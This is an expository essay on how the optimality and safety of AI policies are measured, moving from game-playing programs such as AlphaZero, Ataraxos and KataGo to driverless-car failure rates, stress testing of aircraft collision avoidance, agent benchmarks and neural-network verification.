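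Researchers are still working on approximate attacks that need less computation for larger games. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a search that looks a limited number of moves ahead. If the opponent's policy is fixed, the search can find the best response to it in a single backward pass and needs to consider only the cards the opponent might hold. As with local best response, failing to find a weakness doesn't rule one out.

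### Three or more players

The guarantee that zero exploitability gives in a two-player zero-sum game disappears with a third player.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays 1 to each of them. If everyone chooses heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Everyone choosing tails is also an equilibrium. But if Ann chooses heads while Bob and Carol choose tails, Ann loses 2 each round, even though each player is following one of these equilibria.

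Choosing at random doesn't fully protect Ann either. If Bob and Carol always make the same choice as each other, and Ann picks heads half the time, she loses an average of 1 per round. If she favours one side, they can choose the other and win more from her. The game is symmetrical, so a fair share would be 0, but no policy guarantees Ann an average of more than −1 per round.

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability, for any number of players, as the average of what each player could gain by changing policy while the others keep theirs. This average is zero exactly when the policies form a Nash equilibrium. In the example, it is zero when everyone chooses heads, but that is a property of the three policies together, and Ann's policy doesn't protect her if Bob and Carol both switch.

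Equilibria are also hard to compute with more than two players. The argument that low regret implies low exploitability relies on one player's gains equalling the other's losses. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) reports that an exact method solved three-player Kuhn poker in 1.1 seconds with a four-card deck, but found no solution in eight hours with a five-card deck.

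## From 2016: superhuman programs and what match results show

In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone. Nobody can solve these games on their full boards or compute a best response to such a program, so most of what people know about its strength comes from games it has played.

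### How AlphaZero chooses a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. (AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks for these two jobs.) A tree search then uses both outputs:

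1. The search starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree. It prefers moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far.
2. When it reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree and asks the network for an estimate of the result.
3. It averages this estimate into the value of every move on the path.
4. After many repetitions, the program plays the move with the most visits.

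AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. After each game, it adjusts its network to bring the network's estimates closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to the search's visit counts. The next games use the updated network.

None of this proves that a move is right, because AlphaZero's answer is based on an average of its estimates. Chinook also used estimates, but only to decide what to examine next, and its proof replaced them all with exact results.

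The search can also overlook a strong reply. A common formula for choosing which move to search adds a bonus of c × P × √N / (1 + n) to each move's average value, where P is the probability the network gives the move, N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of visits to the move, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1, the network gives the strong reply a probability of 0.001, an unvisited move counts as 0, and another reply averages 0.5. The search first tries the strong reply when 0.001 × √N exceeds 0.5, which takes 250,000 visits. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions per second, so it would need about three seconds if the position were the one on the board. A position several moves deeper may get only a few hundred visits, too few for the search to try the strong reply.

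### Why self-play should work, and where the argument fails

In an idealized setting, self-play leads to perfect play. The game is finite, its positions can't repeat, and the program has a table with a separate entry for each position. If the program keeps trying every move in every position, and each time sets the position's value to the best value the player to move can reach, the right values spread from the end of the game back to the start. This is also how they spread in the backward method, but here the order is haphazard.

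AlphaZero meets none of these conditions. It trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, about 2.9 billion in total, which is less than one in 10^35 of the legal positions in chess. A network has no separate entry for each position, so correcting one estimate can make another worse. Silver and colleagues added noise to the move probabilities to make the program explore, but its games still concentrated on moves it already favoured. Training can therefore stall once the search finds nothing better than the network's choices in the positions that come up. As with the Bellman equation, agreement on a sample of positions doesn't rule out large errors elsewhere.

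Hidden information causes a further problem, because a program can keep learning to beat its previous version without getting closer to perfect play. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns to beat the last one, the player goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) had to control such cycles when they trained Ataraxos, the Stratego program described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the ranks of each other's pieces. They penalized the program for straying too far from random play and gradually reduced both the penalty and the size of each update. Reducing the penalty too quickly produced fast early gains, but the program could then no longer improve and was often easy to exploit.

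Even extra search can weaken a program. Ataraxos was rated 2,218 with its normal search, compared with 2,095 for its network alone. When the researchers removed a penalty that kept the search close to the network's policy, the rating fell to 1,733 because the search had learned to exploit quirks of the network that other opponents didn't share.

### What an Elo rating measures

These are Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

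E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − E), where K is a constant that controls how quickly ratings respond to new results.

Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the scale has no fixed point for perfect play. A perfect player's rating would depend on how often it beat its opponents. If it won 2 of 100 chess games against the best current program and drew the rest, it would score 0.51 per game, a lead of only 7 points. If it won half the games and drew the other half, the lead would be 191 points. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. A rating curve that levels off doesn't settle the question either, because frequent draws between strong chess players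 compress the scale, as Silver and colleagues note.

A single rating also can't represent a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Three players who beat one another in a circle can all have the same rating, and the Elo formula then predicts even contests where one side always wins. Sokota and colleagues call Elo "useful but flawed" for Stratego, partly because players have to randomize, which can narrow the margins between them.

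### A hundred games without a loss

In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, which had won a world championship for chess programs the year before. AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

The absence of losses puts a limit on how often AlphaZero would lose to Stockfish in a longer match. If the games are independent and AlphaZero loses each with probability p, the chance of n games without a loss is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest loss rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

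1. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
2. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.
3. So p is about 3/n.

For 100 games, the limit is about 3%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 games without a loss, and lowering it to one in a million about 3 million.

This limit applies only to the conditions of the match. Each program had one minute per move, and Stockfish ran 64 threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions. More time, more memory or a different opponent could change the loss rate. The games also have to vary. If both programs always chose the same move in the same position, they would play only two different games, one for each choice of colours, and 100 games would provide no more evidence than two.

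A low loss rate doesn't imply a low error rate, either. A program could make a losing mistake in every game and still never lose, if its opponent never found the refutation.

### When both colours win

Match results alone can sometimes prove that a program makes mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk by the computer scientist Martin Müller, that AlphaZero-type programs win self-play games with both colours. This can't happen with perfect play, because either the same colour would win every game or every game would be a draw. The argument doesn't require knowing which colour should win.

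Match results also give a minimum number of flawed games. Suppose a chess program plays 1,000 games against itself, of which White wins 60, Black wins 10 and 930 are draws. Only one of these results is correct under perfect play. If it is a draw, at least 70 games contain a mistake, and if it is a win for either side, at least 940 do. The real number may be higher, because a game can reach the correct result through two mistakes that cancel out.

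The same reasoning works for matches between different programs. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero played 100 games of Go against an earlier program, AlphaGo Zero, and lost 19 as White and 21 as Black, with no draws. If perfect play wins for White, AlphaZero lost 19 games it could have won, and if perfect play wins for Black, it lost 21. AlphaZero therefore made a decisive mistake in at least 19 games. In chess, AlphaZero's wins with both colours prove that Stockfish made mistakes, but the match doesn't prove that AlphaZero made any.

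The argument doesn't show which moves were wrong. It also fails for games like poker and Stratego, where perfect play involves chance and sometimes loses. A program that draws every game against itself may still play imperfectly, because both sides may overlook the same winning move. According to Haque and colleagues, nobody can generally estimate how far such programs are from perfect play. Endgames with exact solutions are an exception.

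### Contradictions without an answer key

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found another way to prove that a program has made an error without knowing the right answer. They looked for pairs of positions that must have the same value and compared the program's evaluations of them. If two evaluations differ by 1, at least one must be off by 0.5 or more, whatever the true value is.

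They tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero, with four checks:

- If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the evaluation.
- Making the program's own recommended move shouldn't change the evaluation much.
- Swapping the two sides' positions, with everything else adjusted to match, shouldn't change the evaluation for the player to move.
- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change the evaluation.

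The table shows how often the evaluations, on a scale from −1 to 1, differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions tested | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | under 0.01% |
| Swapped sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0% |

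In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because White could now force mate.

Large contradictions were rare, but having the program search eight times as many positions reduced their number by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. When Fluri and colleagues replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm designed to find contradictions, they found up to nine times as many.

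The checks on forced and recommended moves closely resemble the Bellman equation, since both compare a position's value with the value after the best move. They have the same weakness when applied to a sample. A program that evaluated every position as 0 would pass all four checks, even though its evaluations would contain no information about chess. A contradiction proves that an evaluation is wrong, but the program may still choose the right move.

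### What "superhuman" rests on in 2026

The claim that Ataraxos plays Stratego at a superhuman level is one of the best-documented recent claims of its kind. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10^33 possible ways. Sokota and colleagues had Ataraxos play 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, the match took place in July 2025 and *Nature* published the study in its issue of 1 October 2026.

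The researchers gave Niemeijer good reasons to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos. He knew that it would not adapt to him, and they paid him an extra $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. The 20 games were spread over three weeks, so he had time to prepare between them. If the 16 decisive games had been coin flips, the probability of Ataraxos doing at least this well would have been 17/65,536, or about 0.00026. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were far from independent, partly because Niemeijer was adapting. Even assuming independence, one loss in 20 games is compatible with a loss rate of up to about 22%.

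The percentage alone can be misleading. DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego program, won 84% of its games (42 of 50) on a website in 2022. Ataraxos scored 85% against Niemeijer, counting draws as half a win. But Sokota and colleagues say that DeepNash's opponents were far below the top level and didn't know that they were playing a program or that its strategy was fixed. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including one to Niemeijer. The two programs have never played each other, because DeepNash's code no longer works.

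Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report results from many more games in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. Over two months on the public ladder, their agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games (82.5%) and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two highest-rated humans, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

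Straka and colleagues use "superhuman" to mean first in every official standing and every recomputed rating, ahead of every rating group, and significantly ahead of both top players. But the ratings depended on their settings. The estimated chance that some other player was rated at least as high was 0.3% with K = 10 and 25% with K = 40, which gives more weight to recent games.

Zhang and Sandholm (2026) also base a superhuman claim on matches, in Fog of War chess, a form of chess with hidden information. In *General Search Techniques Without Common Knowledge for Imperfect-Information Games*, they report results against the previous best program and leading humans.

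All of these claims concern play against particular people and programs, so they give little information about exploitability, which can be high even when match results are good, as the tests of no-limit poker programs showed. Some authors do not separate superhuman play from optimal play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaGo and the poker program Libratus under the heading "Superhuman and Optimal Performance", although the evidence for both is their success against top professionals.

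### A handicap match in Go

In July 2026, the South Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo, a strong open-source Go program based on AlphaZero, by two games to one. He played with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move as White.

Shin's win doesn't show that KataGo made a mistake, because a two-stone handicap may put White in a lost position, from which even a perfect player could lose every game. Similarly, in the match game described at the beginning, a perfect player who has to move with three matches on the table will lose to anyone who knows the right reply.

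Assuming the terms were the same in all three games and draws were impossible, the results do show that at least one player made a mistake. If Black wins with perfect play from the handicapped start, Shin made a mistake in the game he lost. If White wins, KataGo made a mistake in each of its two losses. A win for Black seems much more likely, because two stones are a large advantage, but nobody has proved it.

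A handicap that makes a match roughly even measures the gap between the two players. Like an Elo rating, it doesn't show how far the stronger player is from perfect play.

### When winning is the only aim

For someone who only wants to win, match results may be better evidence than a measure of distance from perfect play. The goal is then a high average score against the opponents the program will meet, and games against a representative sample of those opponents estimate that score.

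A perfect player can even have worse match results than a flawed one. If chess is a draw, a perfect player may choose any move that keeps the draw, including one that makes it easy for a weaker opponent to draw. A program that sometimes makes mistakes could win more often by setting problems that its opponents fail to solve. The poker program PULPO won an event this way in 2010, although it was easier to exploit than some of its rivals.

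Dharna and colleagues give an example from Gunboat Diplomacy, a seven-player war game in which players can't send each other messages. When Meta's program Diplodocus played Germany, it often built fleets early and left its border with France weakly defended. According to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, most French players didn't attack because they saw no threat in a Germany that relied on fleets. The opening was extremely effective against those players, but a French player who saw the opportunity could have punished it.

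Relying on match results therefore assumes that future opponents will resemble past ones. This assumption may be reasonable for a tournament next month with a known list of entrants. It is much less reasonable if an opponent can study the program at length or train against it, as researchers did to build opponents that repeatedly beat KataGo.

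## From 2016: estimating failure rates in driving and other practical tasks

A chess programmer knows the exact rules, can describe every possible position and knows what counts as a win. An engineer who builds a self-driving car has none of these advantages. No exact rules determine what a cyclist will do next. The engineer cannot describe every possible state, because the state includes facts that no sensor measures, such as whether the driver behind is paying attention. People also disagree about what counts as success, since a car that brakes for every shadow may rarely hit anyone but would be a poor way to carry passengers.

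Engineers therefore usually estimate how often a driving policy fails rather than whether it is optimal. When everyone agrees on what counts as a failure, as with a fatal crash, they can do this without a model of the road by counting crashes and miles driven. If the failure is rare, they need an enormous number of miles.

### How many miles a test needs

In 2013, 32,719 people died in crashes on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel for researchers to show that they have a lower death rate.

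Their simplest case assumes that the cars never kill anyone. The cars would then have to drive about 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or 275 million, miles to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the human one. This figure comes from the same zero-failure bound that was applied to AlphaZero's loss rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

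If deaths do occur, the test has to estimate their rate. A count of x rare events has a random error of about √x, so at 95% confidence the relative error is 1.96/√x. Reducing the relative error to 20% takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving at the human death rate.

Showing that the cars are better than people takes longer still. Suppose their true rate is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock wanted a test with at most a 5% chance of declaring the cars safer when they aren't and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. These requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard errors, so the distance is

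n = 0.872 × 10^−8 × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (1.09 × 10^−8 − 0.872 × 10^−8))² ≈ 11.3 billion miles.

The hundred cars would need more than 500 years. Less serious events are more frequent, so they require far less driving:

| Goal of the test | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
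| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock warned that these figures are optimistic, because developers will change the software during the test and the human fatality rate changes too. The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. Raising the benchmark from 1.09 to 1.4 cuts the required failure-free distance from 275 million to 214 million miles, even though the cars are no safer.

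### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports more than 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost enough for the shortest of the three tests for deaths. The longest would take 11.3 billion miles, about 40 times as many as Waymo has driven. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet covers roughly 50 million a quarter. At that pace, it would reach 11.3 billion in about 55 years.

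For serious injuries, the evidence is already strong. Waymo reports 95% (55) fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. This implies that its cars had about 3 such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, the probability of 3 or fewer crashes would be below 1 in 10^20, so luck can't explain the difference. An error in the human benchmark could explain part of it, but the benchmark would have to be about 19 times too high to explain it all.

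This result mostly concerns injuries that people survived. At the 2013 death rate for human drivers, 271 million miles of driving would lead to about three deaths. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would drive that far without a death about 5% of the time, so even a perfect record would be only borderline evidence that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers.

The choice of benchmark also matters, because a new car protects people better than an old one, whoever drives it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that used two benchmarks. Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than those of the overall driving population and 90% lower than those of people driving recent cars with modern driver-assistance features, so newer vehicles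 account for little of the difference.

An average can also hide large differences between situations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of 56.7 million miles that sorted crashes into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The paper itself compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often either kind of car crashes. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, so the 95% figure can't be assumed to apply to a rural highway in a snowstorm.

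The driving record of earlier versions also does not automatically apply to the next version of the software. Suppose an update introduces a fault that kills someone once in 10 million miles on average, about nine times the 2013 human rate. After a million miles, there is still a 90% chance that the fault has killed nobody. The long record of earlier versions is evidence about the new one only if there is some reason to think that the update preserved what made them safe.

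### Safer than people is not optimal

The comparison with human drivers does not measure the optimality gap. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the reported reduction would be 95% whether other drivers caused all three serious crashes and no policy could have avoided them, or a better policy would have avoided all three. In the first case, Waymo's policy is already as good as possible on this measure. Driving has no exact solution that could show which case is true.

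Passengers also want to reach their destinations without long delays, so avoiding crashes isn't enough. A policy that keeps the car parked would never crash. Defining an optimal policy requires deciding how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and people who decide differently will get different optimal policies. The standard "safer than human drivers" avoids this difficulty because it compares the measured rates at which the policy and human drivers cause one agreed harm.

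### Long tasks and rare faults

Even a small error rate can ruin a long task. Suppose each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the steps are independent and any failure spoils the result. The chance of completing 1,000 steps is then 0.999^1000, or about 37%. To complete them 99% of the time, the policy can make only about one error per 100,000 steps. Confirming such a low rate at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 steps without an error.

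The result depends heavily on steps failing independently. If a hidden fault instead made every step fail in one task out of a thousand, and no step failed in the others, 99.9% of steps would still succeed, but so would 99.9% of tasks. Even with independent errors, a policy that detects and corrects nine out of ten raises its chance of completing 1,000 steps from 37% to about 90%.

If a policy makes a mistake in one state out of 10^12, a tester who checks a million states at random has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. The tester would need about 3 trillion random checks for a 95% chance.

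How much such a fault matters depends on how often the policy reaches that state. If all states are equally common and the system makes a billion decisions a day, the fault will show up about once in 1,000 days. But if one ordinary run in a hundred passes through the faulty state, 300 ordinary runs have a 95% chance of exposing it, while sampling states uniformly will still almost certainly miss it.

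### Importance sampling

Testers can save time by trying dangerous situations more often than they occur in real use and then correcting for this. Importance sampling estimates the failure probability as

P = (1/n) × Σ (p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)) × cᵢ, with the sum over the n tests,

where xᵢ is the situation in test i, p is its probability in real use, q is its probability in the test plan, and cᵢ is 1 if the policy failed and 0 if it didn't.

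Suppose one drive in 10,000 crosses an icy bridge, and the car crashes on a tenth of those crossings but nowhere else. The true rate is one crash per 100,000 drives, so ordinary testing would need about 300,000 drives for a 95% chance of seeing a crash. A tester could instead send half of 1,000 test drives over an icy bridge and see about 50 crashes. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate.

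The weights are only as accurate as the tester's knowledge of how often each situation occurs in real use. If a hard winter makes icy bridges ten times as common, the true crash rate rises tenfold, but the estimate stays the same until the tester updates the weights.

A test plan can also miss an entire kind of failure. Suppose the car also crashes in 1% of drives through tunnels, and 1% of real drives include a tunnel, but only one test drive in a million does. The true crash rate is then 11 per 100,000 drives. In 1,000 test drives, the tester will almost certainly see no tunnel and still estimate 1 per 100,000. If a test does include a tunnel crash, the estimate jumps to about 10 crashes per drive, because that crash has a weight of 10,000. The estimate would be right on average over many repetitions, but that doesn't help someone who can run the test only once.

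### Learning where a policy is likely to fail

Choosing a good test plan requires some idea of where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to predict failures. They used a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. A typical humanoid policy fell about once in 110,000 runs, with the risk depending on its starting posture. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more runs than training took.

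A policy that fails so rarely gives the predictor almost nothing to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained the predictor on failures by earlier, weaker versions of the same policy, which the training process had already recorded. They then used it in two ways:

- To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. The median cost was 5 runs instead of 1,000 for the car, and 33 instead of 110,000 for the humanoid.
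- To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling and chose each starting condition in proportion to p × √f, where f is the predicted probability of failure. If f is exact, this choice gives the smallest random error. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence took 750 runs instead of 11,000 for the car, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

The search saved far more runs because it could stop at the first failure, whereas the estimate had to cover every important kind. But finding a fall in 33 runs doesn't show how often the humanoid falls in ordinary use. To check the estimated rates, Uesato and colleagues ran millions of ordinary simulations, which nobody could do with real cars.

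The method assumes that the finished policy fails in the same kinds of situations as its weaker versions. If training removes the old failures but creates a new one, the predictor may steer the tests away from the new failure. Uesato and colleagues saw a related problem when they simply reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. One of the five humanoid policies passed all of them but could still fall from other postures.

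### Stress testing aircraft collision avoidance

Failures depend on more than the starting condition, because wind, pilots and other vehicles can disturb a system at every step. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. They tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

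1. At each step, the search chooses a random seed, a number that determines the next disturbance in the simulator. In these tests, the disturbances were the pilots' own turns, climbs and changes of speed.
2. It adds the logarithm of the disturbance's probability to the path's score.
3. If the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the path ends with a bonus. If this never happens, the search subtracts the distance at their closest approach.
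4. A tree search uses these scores to decide which seeds to try next.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in a near collision, the most likely one gets the highest score. The search doesn't require access to the internals of ACAS X, because it can return to any earlier point by replaying the same seeds.

Lee and colleagues found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. With equal computing time, ordinary random simulation found none. In one case, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that time. The pilot's aircraft was now the lower one, so the climb took it toward the other.

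Lee and colleagues started from encounters that were already likely to end in a near collision and then searched for the most harmful disturbances, so the 18% is not an accident rate. In a much larger set of 75 million simulated encounters, near collisions occurred in about 3.6 out of 10,000 with ACAS X, 17% fewer than with the older system, TCAS.

They also ran both systems side by side and searched for encounters that only one of them handled safely. They found 28 paths on which only ACAS X had a near collision and 39 on which only TCAS did. So a system can be safer on average than its predecessor and still do worse in some situations.

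For the other 82 encounters, Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether a near collision was impossible or the search had missed it. Unlike a formal proof about a controller, a search that finds nothing can't show that a failure is impossible. The most likely failure may also account for little of the total risk. If one path to failure has a probability of one in a billion and a million other paths each have a tenth of that probability, the others together are 100,000 times as likely as the first.

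The simulator also limits what the search can find. In these tests, the sensors had no noise and the pilots obeyed every instruction after a fixed delay. The simulator left out the early warnings that make real pilots less likely to maneuver suddenly toward another aircraft, so some of the failures are even rarer than the model implies. A new software version or slower pilots can change which failures are possible, so either change requires a new search.

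*TeraSim* (2025) used simulated traffic to estimate an overall crash rate for the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. It estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate the paper cites. The simulator gave the software exact information about surrounding objects, which would make driving easier than on a real road, but the simulated traffic may have been more dangerous than real traffic. The figure is hard to apply to actual roads without a comparison between simulated and real crashes of the same system.

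### Language-model agents

A language-model agent operates a computer by writing commands and reading the results. Its state includes all the text it has read and written, along with the files, programs and websites it can reach. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 words and word fragments and the model can read 100,000 of them at once, there are 10^500,000 possible texts of that length, before counting the states of the computer.

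Importance sampling is difficult here because nobody knows how likely each situation is in real use, which depends on what users will ask and what websites will contain. Developers therefore rely mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a scoring rule.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, summarizes its results as a time horizon. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. Since May 2026, the page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR (2026) counted 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

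Five tasks are too few to show much, since an agent that would succeed on 55% of similar tasks still has about a 5% chance of solving all five. METR runs each agent six times per task, but the results of repeated runs on the same task are far from independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Thirty runs on five tasks are therefore much weaker evidence than single runs on 30 tasks.

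A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. Showing 99% reliability at one task length, with 95% confidence, would require about 300 tasks of that length with no failures, which is more than the whole suite contains.

The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The kind of work matters even more. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer visually. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

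An agent that repairs its mistakes doesn't follow the simple formula from the example with 1,000 steps, so we can't use that formula to calculate longer horizons from an error rate per step. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A benchmark of short tasks may give an agent few chances to show whether it can repair its mistakes.

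### What a saturated benchmark establishes

People call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score close to the maximum. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores on it.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and Astra's best score with it was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness.

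The policy under test is therefore the model together with its harness. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

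The 99.9% is good evidence that Astra, with this harness, can learn and complete almost all of these games. It also means the benchmark can barely distinguish Astra from a better system. But it doesn't show that Astra plays optimally. ARC Prize found that on 96% of levels, Astra used fewer actions than the median among people who completed the level, but the fewest possible could be lower still.

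ARC Prize also notes that the games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, and that they don't represent the open-endedness of the real world. A website that an agent uses at work may change overnight, and a score from a fixed set of games doesn't measure how often the agent will fail in the new states.

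## From 2017: proving safety properties and bounds instead of optimality

A proof can cover infinitely many situations, while tests cover only the ones that testers try. But researchers can rarely prove that a learned policy is optimal, so they prove weaker claims instead. For example, they might prove that an aircraft controller always orders a turn when another aircraft is approaching head-on, or that a policy's total reward is almost as high as the best possible.

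### Pushing a whole region through a network

Many neural networks consist of simple units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise, which we can write as max(0, z). Take a network with one input x and two of these units:

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Suppose x can be any number from −1 to 1, and someone claims that the output y never exceeds 1.5. Nobody can test every x, but a program can work out the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct, but it doesn't prove the claim because it includes values above 1.5.

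The range is too wide because it ignores the fact that a and b can't both be large. Verification programs have two main ways to recover this information:

- **Splitting.** If x is between 0 and 1, then b is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then a is 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the claim holds.
- **Linear bounds.** The program can keep a formula in x for each unit instead of a plain range. Here, a is never more than (x + 1)/2 and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. Adding these gives y ≤ 1 for every x, without any splitting.

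Splitting can always settle the question in principle, but each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs could have 2^300 cases, about 2 × 10^90.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some input within given limits makes a neural network produce an output within given limits. Such an input is a short certificate, because anyone can check it by running the network on it.

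The proof that the problem is hard translates satisfiability into networks. Suppose a condition requires at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ to be true, where 1 means true and 0 means false. The expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network that adds up n of these expressions can output n only if all n conditions can hold together. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Proving that a network has no bad input is therefore a coNP problem, like proving that a policy never loses a short game.

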